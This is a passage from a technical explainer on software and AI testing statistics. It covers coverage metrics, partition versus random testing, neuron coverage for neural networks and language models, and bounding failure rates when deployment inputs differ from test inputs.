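The missing mass, which is the total probability of classes not yet seen, does not include failures within classes that have already appeared. Suppose 100 of the tested conversations concern doses of medicine, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 200 such questions. It has about a 61 percent chance of passing all 100 tests, and the subject counts as seen after the first. Finer classes, such as one for each drug, would hide fewer failures, but more classes would appear only once, which would raise the estimated missing mass. The estimate is 100 percent if every distinct prompt is its own class and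 none repeats, and it is zero from the second test on if all prompts belong to one class, however often the chatbot fails.

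## What covering every cell says about remaining failures

A tester can also try to leave no class of input untested. Software engineers track this with a *coverage metric*, which divides a system's inputs or behaviours into *cells* and measures the share that the tests have visited. In *statement coverage*, each cell is a statement in the program, and a test visits it by executing it. In *branch coverage*, each cell is a possible outcome of a decision in the code, so full coverage requires testing every "if" with its condition both true and false. Other metrics use categories of input, such as languages or weather conditions, or combinations of parameters, such as heavy rain at night.

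### Visited and unvisited cells

Relating coverage to risk is easiest when the cells do not overlap. Statements do overlap, because one run usually executes many of them, but a tester can sort inputs by the exact set of statements they execute, so that each input belongs to one cell. Let P(c) be the probability that an input in use belongs to cell c, and let p_c be the failure rate among the inputs in that cell. The failure rate in use is then

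p_P = Σ P(c) × p_c.

The unvisited cells add at most their total probability, the missing mass, to this sum. Once testing has visited every cell, they add nothing, and the whole failure rate comes from failures inside visited cells.

Suppose there are K equally common cells and the tester draws one input at random from each. The probability that all K tests pass is the product of the K values 1 − p_c. This is at most (1 − p_P)^K, the probability that K random tests would all pass, because a product of K nonnegative numbers is never larger than the Kth power of their average. The usual bound therefore holds with n = K, and covering every cell does not tighten it. For example, if a chatbot's users ask about twenty equally common subjects and it passes one randomly drawn question on each, the failure rate is below 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, the same bound that passing twenty random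 tests would give.

One test per subject can show even less when some subjects are more common than others. If one subject makes up 90 percent of use and the system passes its one test on that subject, the overall failure rate could still be 85 percent.

Many metrics also count coarser cells than the ones in the formula. A program with twenty independent "if" decisions in a row has 40 branch outcomes. Two tests can cover them all, one where every condition is true and one where every condition is false. But the outcomes can combine in 2^20 ways, so these two tests reach 100 percent branch coverage and leave more than a million combinations untried.

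### When one pass is enough for a cell

Full coverage certifies safety if the system fails either everywhere or nowhere in each cell. One passing test then rules out failures in its whole cell, so passing a test in every cell rules out all failures. The program that doubles numbers instead of squaring them does not meet this condition, because it passes on 2 and fails on 3, which are in the same cell.

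*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes each cell as "an indivisible collection". Any reason to treat some of a cell's inputs differently would be a reason to divide it further. However, a tester who sees no reason to divide a cell has not shown that the system treats all its inputs alike. Smaller cells are more likely to be uniform, but there are more of them to test. If every input has its own cell, each cell is uniform (counting the random draw as part of the input), but full coverage then means trying every input.

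A weaker form of the condition can also be useful. Suppose the tester knows that any cell containing failures fails on at least a tenth of its inputs. If 29 random tests in every cell all pass, the tester can then conclude with 95 percent confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three, that the system has no failures. If the minimum share is one in a thousand, each cell needs 2,995 tests. The tester has to get this minimum share from knowledge of how the system works, not from the tests, because a cell that fails on one input in a million would almost certainly pass them too.

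### Smoothness and its cost

In physical systems, that knowledge can be a limit on how much a small change in the situation changes the outcome. Suppose 20 numbers between 0 and 1 describe a simulated traffic situation, including speeds, distances and the grip of the road. The engineers know that shifting each number by at most 0.05 changes the closest distance between the car and a pedestrian by less than a metre. If the car stays at least a metre from the pedestrian in one test, it can't hit them in any situation within that range, which is a small cube with sides of 0.1.

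Such a cube fills 0.1^20, or 10^-20, of the space of situations. Covering the whole space takes at least 10^20 tests, wherever the tester places them, and a regular grid needs exactly that many. Running them at a billion simulations a second would take about 3,200 years. If five numbers were enough to describe a situation, the grid would need only 100,000 tests. Halving the sides of the cells multiplies the number of tests by 2^20, or about a million. Near misses cover much less of the space. If the limit scales in proportion, a test in which the car passes ten centimetres from the pedestrian certifies a cube with sides of only 0.01, whose volume is 10^-40.

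The limit on the rate of change needs its own justification, because a finite number of tests can't rule out a sudden change between them. Rushby's objection that a program's behavior, unlike a bridge's, can change suddenly applies here. For text, it is also unclear which inputs count as close, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

Testers can run far fewer tests if they cover only combinations of two parameters. If each of the 20 numbers has ten possible levels, there are 190 pairs of parameters and 100 combinations of levels for each pair, or 19,000 cells. Each test visits 190 of them. A random test visits any given cell with probability 1/100, so whatever cells remain, some test visits at least one percent of them. Repeatedly choosing such a test leaves at most 19,000 × 0.99^n cells after n tests. This is less than one when n is 981, so 981 tests are enough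 to cover every cell. These tests will reveal any failure that depends only on the levels of two parameters, but they may miss a failure that requires particular levels of three, which affects one combination in a thousand.

### Partition testing against random testing

*Partition testing* divides the inputs into non-overlapping cells and draws at least one test from each. In a 1984 simulation, Duran and Ntafos found only a marginal difference between this method and drawing the same number of tests at random from all inputs, although covering every cell seems like it should find more failures. Ntafos (2001), in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, likewise reports that the early studies found no significant advantage for partition testing.

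A small example shows how much depends on the choice of cells. A system has 1,000 possible inputs and fails on ten of them. A random tester draws ten inputs from the whole set, possibly repeating some, while a partition tester divides the set into ten cells and draws one input from each.

| Method | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| Random testing | 9.6% |
| One cell consists of exactly the ten failing inputs | 100% |
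| Ten cells of 100 inputs, with one failing input in each | 9.6% |
| Ten cells of 100 inputs, with all the failing inputs in one cell | 10.0% |
| Nine cells of one input each and one of 991, which contains all the failing inputs | 1.0% |

In the last row, the partition tester uses nine of the ten tests on inputs that always pass. The tenth has a 10 in 991 chance of finding a failure, so this partition is just over a tenth as likely as random testing to find one.

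Partition testing does better than random testing if all cells have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Weyuker and Jeng (1991) proved this in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, as Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995) explain in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*. Chen and Yu extended the result to cells of different sizes, provided each cell receives tests in proportion to its size. Chan and colleagues consider the extension more useful in practice because common partitioning methods usually produce unequal cells.

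The proof uses the same inequality as before. The probability that partition testing misses every failure is the product of the pass rates in the cells. This can't exceed the corresponding power of the average pass rate, which is the probability for random testing. The two are equal if all cells have the same failure rate, so partition testing does at least as well as random testing, but not always better. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, also describe the worst case for partition testing and show when it is as good as random testing.

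In the example, though, equal cells raise the chance of finding a failure from 9.6 percent to at most 10 percent. Adding an eleventh random test instead would raise it to 10.5 percent and would probably take less work than devising a partition.

A large gain requires cells that separate the failing inputs from the rest. This is why Hamlet and Taylor distinguish between finding failures and gaining confidence. They conclude that partition testing is more valuable when testers base narrow cells on the failures they expect, for example by concentrating on a subroutine that seems likely to contain mistakes. They find that partition testing as people usually practise it has little value for gaining confidence from successful tests. A clean run would be excellent evidence if the tester's suspicions were right, as in the second row of the table. But the tester can't tell from the clean run itself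 whether they were right, and if they were wrong, the last row could apply instead.

*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, calls some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing incorrect and uses a real application to show that the method is useful. The table is consistent with both views, since a partition can do far better or far worse than random testing. All these comparisons use the chance of finding at least one failure. That measure counts a failure that users meet every day the same as one they will never meet, so it is of little use for estimating the residual risk.

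### What code coverage predicts

Whether real programs have nearly uniform cells is an empirical question. Researchers usually study it with *mutants*, which are copies of a program in which a tool has inserted one small fault, such as a reversed condition. A set of tests, or *test suite*, kills a mutant if at least one test fails on that mutant.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. For each program, they drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on from its developers' tests, making 1,000 suites of each size and 31,000 in total. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed, then compared the two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both measures rank the suites in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

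Across suites of all sizes, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 for each program. But larger suites both cover more code and kill more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes also compared suites of the same size, and τ always fell. It dropped from at least 0.80 to essentially zero for Joda Time, a date-handling library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents.

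They also calculated the share of mutants each suite killed among those in code it had executed. This second measure isolates the failures inside visited cells. Once they controlled for suite size, its correlation with coverage was generally low, while the first measure's was moderate. For the database program HSQLDB, the correlation was −0.35 even before controlling for size, so suites that executed more code tended to test it less thoroughly. These results fit the decomposition of risk, in which visiting more cells reduces the risk from unvisited cells but reveals little about failures in visited ones.

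Stronger kinds of coverage hardly helped. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared statement coverage with branch coverage and with a stricter kind, similar to what an American aviation standard requires for the most critical aircraft software. The suites ranked almost identically on all three measures, and the researchers concluded that the aviation requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality. This goes further than their data allow, because the standard demands full coverage and their suites rarely came close to it. Some earlier studies had found that coverage starts to matter only at very high levels.

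The study also leaves out the faults that matter most for residual risk. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them, and no general method can identify them all. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore excluded every mutant that the developers' complete suite failed to kill, which was up to 35 percent of the total. This treats each complete suite as if it missed no faults, even though Apache POI's suite executes only 67 percent of the program's statements.

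At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared whole test suites across many open-source projects and found that statement coverage predicted the share of killed mutants better than branch or path coverage did. Adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that size and coverage are so closely related that a statistical model can't reliably separate their effects.

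Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes helped write a joint paper on the dispute. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should not hold size fixed in this way. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or cover some code, and the number of tests follows from that rather than from a target. If better coverage leads to larger suites and larger suites find more faults, then comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the effect of coverage.

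They also object that a correlation can't reach 1 when one of the two quantities is a simple yes or no, such as whether a suite finds a particular fault. If coverage scores are normally distributed, the correlation can be at most about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault, and 0.58 when 90 percent do. One real fault in their data makes 23 of 6,068 tests fail. A suite made of a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91 percent of the time, so the correlation can be at most 0.56, and a researcher could mistake that maximum for a moderate relationship. This objection applies more to studies of single faults than to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite on thousands of mutants.

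Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults from Java programs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept each test that increased coverage, until no test could increase it further. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and compared the resulting suites with random suites of the same size. On average, the suites chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault, so coverage does help in choosing tests.

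But these smaller suites were substantially less likely to find the fault than the complete suites they came from, even though both had the same coverage. The only difference was that the complete suites visited many cells more often. This is direct evidence that real cells are not uniform. When Chen and colleagues instead kept the tests that killed additional mutants, most of the smaller suites still found the fault.

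Their paper also proposes a measure of how far a cell is from uniform. The *probabilistic coupling* between a cell and a known fault is the share of tests visiting the cell that reveal the fault. If two tests execute a statement and one reveals the fault, the coupling is 0.5. A coupling of 1 means that every test that executes the statement reveals the fault. Testers can calculate the coupling only for faults someone has already found, so they can't use it to check whether the cells are uniform for the faults that remain.

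### The cost of further discovery

The remaining cells become harder to reach as testing goes on. By the rule of three, about 3/q random tests give a 95 percent chance of visiting a cell of probability q. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how this affects large fuzzing campaigns. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and recorded when each campaign reached new code or found a bug.

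Doubling the number of machines let a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time. But in a fixed time, each doubling added only about as many new discoveries as the one before, so the number of machines needed for each further discovery grew exponentially. Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example in which Google increases its fuzzing from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finds five more critical bugs in a month. At that rate, each new bug takes about 2.5 times as many machines as the last, and finding another five would take 250 million machines.

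They simulated a doubling of machines by halving the recorded time of every discovery, rather than by running more machines. This assumes that machines share their finds instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97 percent of the variation in most of their data. The evidence is thinner for security holes than for code coverage, because only 25 of the programs contained known security holes.

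A simple model produces the same pattern. Suppose one input in ten triggers the first bug, one in a hundred the second, one in a thousand the third, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the number of random tests then finds about one more bug, and repairing that bug cuts the failure rate to about a tenth of what it was. The average failure rate can therefore fall steadily even though testers find new bugs slowly. Slow discovery is a much bigger problem for a tester who wants to show that no bugs remain, because the model contains infinitely many.

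### When random tests stop reaching new code

Testers often stop when further tests no longer increase coverage. Walkinshaw and colleagues use PAC learning to calculate in advance how many random tests it takes to reach that point. They assume that each of a program's k statements runs on every input, on some inputs or on none, which gives 3^k possible patterns. A statement that has run in every test so far presumably always runs, and one that has run in no test presumably never does. A later input contradicts this pattern if it skips a statement that every test ran, or runs one that no test did.

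A pattern that more than a share ε of inputs would contradict survives n random tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). There are 3^k patterns, so the chance that any bad one survives is at most 3^k × e^(−εn). This is no larger than alpha if

n ≥ (k × ln 3 + ln(1/alpha)) / ε.

Walkinshaw and colleagues illustrate the formula with a short program that takes three side lengths and decides what kind of triangle they form. The program has 16 blocks of statements, and with ε and alpha both at 10 percent, the formula gives 199 tests. One block can never run because an earlier check excludes the inputs that would lead to it, so no amount of testing could reach 100 percent coverage. In general, no procedure can decide which statements are unreachable, so a tester who reaches 80 percent may not know whether more tests could cover the rest. The bound avoids this problem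 because it concerns only code that the random inputs can reach.

However, the paper interprets ε as the share of statements that the tests may have missed, and the formula does not guarantee a limit on that share. If the side lengths are random whole numbers from 1 to 100, only one input in 10,000 has three equal sides. All 199 tests miss that case about 98 percent of the time. The guarantee still holds, because a later input will very rarely contradict the pattern, but it would also hold if half of the program's code ran only when all three sides were equal. Walkinshaw and colleagues acknowledge that such rarely executed code could make their bound unreliable.

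They checked the bound on 7,198 Java classes (units of code), comparing the coverage after the calculated number of tests with that of a second set twice as large. In 99.7 percent of the classes, the median difference was at most 10 percent of the statements. For mutants, the figure was 99.6 percent. This check is weak for code that rarely runs. A class with 14 statements gets 177 tests in one set and 354 in the other, and about 95 percent of the time neither set runs a branch that is reached by one input in 10,000. The class then looks saturated although part of it has never run.

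The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of statements. A program with a million statements needs about 22 million tests if ε and alpha are both 5 percent. A tester who doesn't need to know the number of tests in advance can use far fewer by running a fresh batch, as when estimating the missing mass. If 22 fresh tests all fit the pattern from the earlier ones, then at 90 percent confidence at most 10 percent of inputs would contradict it. The triangle program needed 199 tests for the same guarantee. Both methods, like the Good-Turing estimate, require a fixed distribution of inputs.

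Walkinshaw and colleagues also tested an autonomous driving system in CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded which code statements ran during 2,400 drives and compared the coverage from all the drives with the coverage from random samples of the size the formula gave. For the files they report, about 250 to 1,200 drives were enough to reach nearly the same coverage as all 2,400. But even the full set ran only 9 to 64 percent of the statements, depending on the file, and more drives of the same kind would be unlikely to run much of the rest.

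Even the statements that did run reveal little about how such a system drives, because it relies on a neural network that performs largely the same calculations on every camera image. One drive can therefore execute nearly all of the network's code, even if no pedestrian steps into the road.

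## Coverage metrics for neural networks and language models

A neural network runs nearly the same code on every input, so its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage for fifteen networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten random inputs were enough to execute every line of code in all fifteen, and one input was enough for most. Testers can't use a metric that reaches 100 percent after one test to decide when to stop, so researchers have looked for other things to cover, first inside the network and then among its inputs.

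### Active neurons

A *neuron* is a small unit that adds up the outputs of the previous layer of neurons, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a simple function to the total. Pei and colleagues call a neuron active on an input if its output exceeds a threshold t. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

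Here N is the set of neurons and T is the set of tests. (The formula printed in the paper mistakenly has "all" instead of "some".) Suppose a network has eight neurons and a picture of a red car activates five of them. Coverage is then 5/8. Adding a picture of a face that activates two of the other three raises coverage to 7/8.

At a threshold of 0.75, the ten random inputs that executed all the code activated at most 33 percent of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3 percent in the largest. Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to detect a different feature, so activating more neurons exercises more of what the network has learned. Neuron coverage responds to the variety of the inputs. In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared only 46.

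But its cells overlap, as statements do, so a few tests can activate every neuron while reaching only a few of the possible combinations of active neurons. The digit recogniser has up to 2^268 such combinations, or about 5 × 10^80.

A test set can activate every neuron in a network that still misclassifies some of the inputs in that set. The complete test set for the PDF malware detectors activated all of their neurons, but the detectors misclassified between 3.5 and 3.9 percent of its files.

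DeepXplore also generates tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until one network's output differs from the others', while also trying to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. When Pei and colleagues added the second goal for digit images, coverage rose by just over one percentage point, but the program found 10 to 14 percent fewer inputs that produced different outputs in each of three runs. They still considered the second goal useful because the images found with it were more diverse, meaning that their pixels differed more from those of the original image. But the program could only brighten or darken a whole image in this experiment, so a greater difference meant a larger change in brightness, which is weak evidence that the program had found different kinds of mistake.

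### Ranges of activity

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, use finer cells. They run the training data through the network, record each neuron's lowest and highest output, and divide the range between them into k equal sections. *k-multisection neuron coverage* is the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = Σ (sections of neuron n reached by T) / (k × |N|),

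where the sum runs over all neurons. If a neuron's outputs lay between 0 and 10 in training and k is 5, tests that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of its five sections. An output of 12 lies outside the range, in what Ma and colleagues call the corner-case region. *Neuron boundary coverage* is the share of these outer regions, two per neuron, that the tests reach.

A single input places each neuron's output in at most one of its k sections, so it covers at most 1/k of all sections. With k = 100, full coverage takes at least 100 tests, and 100 could be enough for a network of any size.

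Ma and colleagues tried to show that the metrics indicate how well a test set can find defects by using *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make the network err. Adding these examples to ordinary test data raised coverage. But almost any additional inputs can raise coverage, as larger test suites do for ordinary programs. A fair comparison would add the same number of altered inputs that the network still gets right.

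### Surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that counting neurons discards information about how unusual each input is. They measure an input's *surprise* by comparing the neuron outputs it produces with those the training data produced. One version estimates the density f(x) of the training data's outputs near those of input x and uses −log f(x), which is large where training examples are scarce. The other is a ratio of distances:

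DSA(x) = a / b.

Here a is the distance from x to the nearest training example that the network puts in the same class, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one in another class. If b = 8, the surprise is 0.25 when a = 2 and 1.5 when a = 12.

*Surprise coverage* divides the range of surprise values from zero to some upper limit into equal buckets and gives the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and four buckets, tests with surprise values of 0.25, 0.4 and 1.5 cover half of the buckets. Doubling the limit while keeping the buckets the same width would reduce coverage to a quarter. The tester has to choose the limit because, as Kim and colleagues point out, an input's surprise value can be arbitrarily high. For a network that classifies animals, a picture of a traffic sign would have a high surprise value but be a pointless test.

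Detectors based on surprise are good at recognising known attacks. Kim and colleagues' best detector for handwritten digits ranked every adversarial image above every ordinary one. Their best detector for small photographs ranked a random adversarial image above a random ordinary one 94.5 percent of the time.

Surprise metrics can miss mistakes that a network learned from its training data. In one experiment, Pei and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on data in which 30 percent of the nines were labelled as ones. If such a network learns to read a certain style of nine as a one, a new nine in that style will closely resemble training images that the network also reads as ones, so its surprise will be low even though the answer is wrong.

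### Whether higher coverage goes with more failures

Doubts about these metrics appeared early. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion in its title. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) repeats other researchers' doubts that raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal when generating tests. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that coverage metrics were ineffective and inefficient for deciding which tests to run first.

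*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) made a fair comparison between text changes that cause a language model to make errors and changes that don't. It took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two sets of 5,000 altered copies, changing a few letters or words in each copy. The model's answers stayed the same for one set and became wrong for the other. For example, when the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed its answer.

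Adding the harmless copies raised coverage by an average of 4.6 percentage points across 33 combinations of metric and model type, and adding the adversarial ones raised it by 4.8. (These averages come from the paper's table. Its abstract gives the difference as 0.32 percent and one passage gives it as 0.28.) The difference is probably real, since it was statistically significant in 16 of 26 comparisons, but on any of these figures it is far too small to help a tester judge whether a set of tests contains failures.

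BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, classified all 5,000 original texts correctly, and these texts activated practically every neuron at the lowest threshold. Yet Ren and colleagues could produce 5,000 slightly different texts that BERT got wrong. Unusual neuron activity did not reliably indicate errors either. Across the three main models, correctly classified texts alone reached between 45 and 50 percent of the outer regions that *DeepGauge* associates with corner cases.

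The metrics did better at detecting repetition. Ren and colleagues replaced the original texts with slight variants of a small subset, which reduced the variety of the tests but not their number. They also tried a larger set of such variants, which should score between the original texts and the first set. The scores followed the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. For Llama-2, boundary coverage fell from 45 to 26 percent. This could help someone who suspects that 3,000 tests are just paraphrases of a few hundred prompts.

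Defenders of coverage metrics mostly reply that testers need better ones. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still treats neuron activity as the right basis for deciding whether tests have covered all possible cases. Ren and colleagues tested two newer metrics, with mixed results. One measures how the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together, and it fell every time they added adversarial examples. The other is designed to recover the causal links between neurons. In models of the same type as Llama-2, it rose by 0.6 percentage points with adversarial examples and by 0.1 with harmless changes, which is at least the right pattern. Ren and colleagues recommend using several metrics together to complement other tests.

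*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) objects that high coverage shows only that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training. If the training data lacked something that matters in use, the network may have no neurons that respond to it, and a test set with the same omission could still reach full coverage. A better metric would not remove this problem.

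It is uncertain how far the 2026 results apply to current models. The models studied date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest that Ren and colleagues list has 7 billion weights. They also averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which could hide a strong reaction to one word in a long prompt. The failures were mostly wrong labels, whereas safety testers worry more about harmful replies. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) is closer to that concern because it studies coverage through jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards.

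### Combinations of conditions

Cells defined on the input side, such as "blurred image in bright light", are much easier to interpret than the inactivity of a particular neuron, which has no obvious practical meaning. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing framework in which the user chooses several ways of altering an input and a few levels of severity for each. Every combination of levels is a cell. Three alterations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 6^3 = 216 cells, and four give 1,296.

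The framework tests only 91 of the 216 cells, those with at most two alterations. For each, it measures the share of altered inputs that the model still classifies correctly. *TestifAI* then trains a second model on these results to predict the other 125 cells, because alterations often interact. A lane detector might work with either fog or motion blur but fail with both. If alterations acted independently, multiplying the measured accuracies would give the rest. For example, accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent under three separate alterations would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, under all three.

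Arif and colleagues checked the predictions by running all 216 combinations on five tasks. Four tasks involved images. In the fifth, RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, had to recognise equivalent questions despite typos, synonyms and contractions. More than 90 percent of the predictions were within ten percentage points of the measured accuracy. That figure includes the 91 combinations the second model had learned from, so up to about a sixth of the rest could be off by more than ten points.

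This is evidence that results for pairs often carry over to triples. But the method, like any test of pairs, can miss a failure that needs three particular conditions together. It is also unsuited to finding rare failures because, to save time, it stops testing a cell once successive batches of 100 inputs give nearly the same accuracy. If the model passes every test in a few such batches, its failure rate in that cell could still be about one percent.

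### Topics, risks and similar prompts

Testers of language models often sort prompts by topic or type of harm, so coverage includes only the categories that the taxonomy's designers thought of. For example, a taxonomy with 12 types of harm, 10 languages and 5 styles of request would have 600 cells, one for each combination. Testing one prompt per cell would give full coverage but almost no evidence about any single cell.

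To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one percent in every cell, the tester needs 299 random tests without a failure in each of the 600 cells, or 179,400 tests in all. The tester does not need to correct for the number of cells, because the claim requires all 600 to pass, and any cell with a failure rate above one percent has less than a 5 percent chance of passing its 299 tests.

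A harm that nobody listed has no cell, so it can't lower the coverage score. A developer could check for such gaps by sorting harmful replies that users report after release into the existing categories. If many fit none, the taxonomy is incomplete. If many fall into categories where the model passed every test, the categories are too coarse or their test prompts are unrepresentative. The studies of neuron coverage and *TestifAI* don't provide this check, because they rely on failures that researchers produced themselves.

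Testers can avoid fixed categories by using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes for each text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They might count a prompt from actual use as covered if it lies within a distance r of some tested prompt:

Coverage = (sampled prompts within r of a test) / (all sampled prompts).

If 920 of 1,000 sampled prompts have a test within distance r, coverage is 92 percent. The tester picks the embedding model and r, and can reach 100 percent by making r large enough. As with blind-spot mass, the score means little unless the tester can justify the size of the cells. A small distance also does not guarantee similar behaviour, since one wrong letter in "medicine" changed a model's answer.

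### From coverage to a failure rate

The failure rate in use depends on how often users' inputs fall in each cell and how often the system fails there. Neuron coverage measures neither, even with finer sections, because it records only whether some test has reached each cell.

*TestifAI* reports accuracy for each cell but not how often each cell occurs in use. Arif and colleagues weight all cells equally when averaging accuracy, so the 125 cells with three alterations make up 58 percent of the total score. Suppose a model fails on 40 percent of inputs in those cells and on one percent everywhere else. The equally weighted failure rate is 24 percent, but if all three alterations occur together in only one percent of actual use, the true rate is 1.4 percent. A developer who knows how often each combination occurs can reweight the cells, although errors of several percentage points in the predictions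 still rule out claims about very low failure rates.

If the sampled prompts come from actual use, embedding coverage shows that about 8 percent of use lies far from any test, but not how often the system fails in the other 92 percent. Even if the system never failed there, its overall failure rate could be as high as 8 percent. Running the system on the same 1,000 prompts and judging the replies would be far more informative, because finding no failures would put the rate below 0.3 percent without any assumption about similar prompts. Embedding coverage is more useful for finding neglected topics to test.

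Testing surprising inputs could tighten the bound on the failure rate if the tester knew that failures concentrate among them. Suppose the system fails at rate p on the most surprising tenth of inputs in actual use, and at most a tenth as often on the rest. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.1p + 0.9 × p/10 = 0.19p. If the system passes 1,000 random tests from the surprising tenth, p is below 0.3 percent and the overall rate is below 0.06 percent. This bound is about five times lower than the one from passing 1,000 random tests drawn from all use. The improvement depends entirely on the assumed factor of ten. Passing the tests can't confirm that assumption, and a network that had learned from mislabelled nines could violate it.

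## When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

A system can fail on inputs that are rare in testing but common in use, so a test with no failures on inputs drawn from Q does not by itself bound the failure rate under P. Kaur points out that drawing conclusions about use requires an assumption that links the two distributions.

### A car in the snow

Suppose a developer tests a driverless car on 10,000 randomly chosen drives, about one in 1,000 of them in snow, and sees no failures. The rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate on drives like those tested is below 0.03 percent. The developer then sells the car in a region where 30 percent of winter drives are in snow. A car that failed on 30 percent of snowy drives and on no others would fail on 0.03 percent of drives like those tested, so it would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 10,000 tests. In the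 new region it would fail on 9 percent of winter drives.

That is 300 times the rate in testing, because snow is 300 times as common in the new region. In general, if no input is more than R times as probable in use as in testing, then

p_P ≤ R × p_Q,

since each failing input adds at most R times as much to the failure rate in use as it does to the failure rate in testing. After n clean tests, the 95 percent bound on the failure rate in use is therefore about 3R/n. The limit R is the linking assumption. If the developer had never tested the car in snow, there would be no such limit, and the car might fail on every snowy drive.

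The limit has to hold for every kind of input, which is hard to check. For example, the snowy test drives might all have taken place on flat roads in daylight, while the new region has steep roads and long nights. Snow would still be 300 times as common as in testing, but testing would have included no icy slopes in the dark, so the ratio for those would be infinite and the bound of 9 percent would no longer hold.

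Testing in the region itself would solve the problem. If the car passed 10,000 winter drives there, about 3,000 of them in snow, its failure rate in the region would be below 0.03 percent. But if nobody has noticed how testing differs from use, the developer has no reason to run the extra tests, and Srivastava's bound for passive testers applies.

### Reweighting the results

When some tests fail and the tester knows both distributions, *importance weighting* can convert the results into an estimate for actual use. Each result counts in proportion to how much more probable its input is in use than in testing:

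estimate = (1/n) Σ [P(x_i)/Q(x_i)] × loss_i,

where the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. An input x turns up in testing with probability Q(x) and then counts P(x)/Q(x) times, so on average it contributes P(x), as it would in use. The estimate is therefore correct on average, provided that every input that occurs in use can also occur in testing.

The weighted estimate can vary widely. Suppose the car fails on 10 percent of snowy drives and on no others, so its true failure rate in the new region is 3 percent. Each failure in snow has a weight of 300. Among 10,000 test drives, the developer can expect one such failure, which would give an estimate of exactly 3 percent. But there is a 37 percent chance of no failures, which would give an estimate of zero, and an 18 percent chance of two, which would give an estimate of 6 percent. The standard deviation of the estimate is 3 percentage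 points, as large as the true rate. With 10,000 drives in the new region, it would be 0.17 points. The weighted estimate would need about 300 times as many test drives to match that.

The variance of the estimate is at most the average squared weight, Σ P(x)²/Q(x), divided by n. This average equals 1 when P and Q are the same and is about 90 in the example. Subtracting 1 from it gives the *chi-squared divergence* of P from Q. The divergence grows quickly when P gives substantial probability to inputs that are rare under Q, because each weight P(x)/Q(x) is squared.

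Reweighting doesn't help when testing finds no failures, because the estimated failure rate is zero whatever the weights. The tester is left with the bound 3R/n. Reweighting is also harder for language models, because nobody can work out the probability of a given conversation in testing or in use. Testers can only weight broad categories, such as languages or topics, and have to assume that the conversations within each category are alike.

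### Many environments at once

A system may also be deployed in several environments, each with its own distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues showed that measuring the failure rate in each of m environments to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² tests if the environments share no inputs. If they overlap, the tester can draw all the tests from one distribution and reweight the same results for each environment.

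The cost depends on the environment that q represents worst. Wu and colleagues define the *chi-squared radius* V as the largest chi-squared divergence of any environment from q, when the tester has chosen q to make this largest value as small as possible. They prove that on the order of

(1 + V) × ln(m/alpha) / ε²

tests are enough to estimate all m failure rates at once.

If each environment consists of one distinct input, the best q samples all m inputs equally often. A result has a weight of m in its own environment and zero in all others. The average squared weight is m, so V is m − 1, and the formula gives m/ε² times the logarithm. Reweighting saves no tests here because each test is relevant to only one environment.

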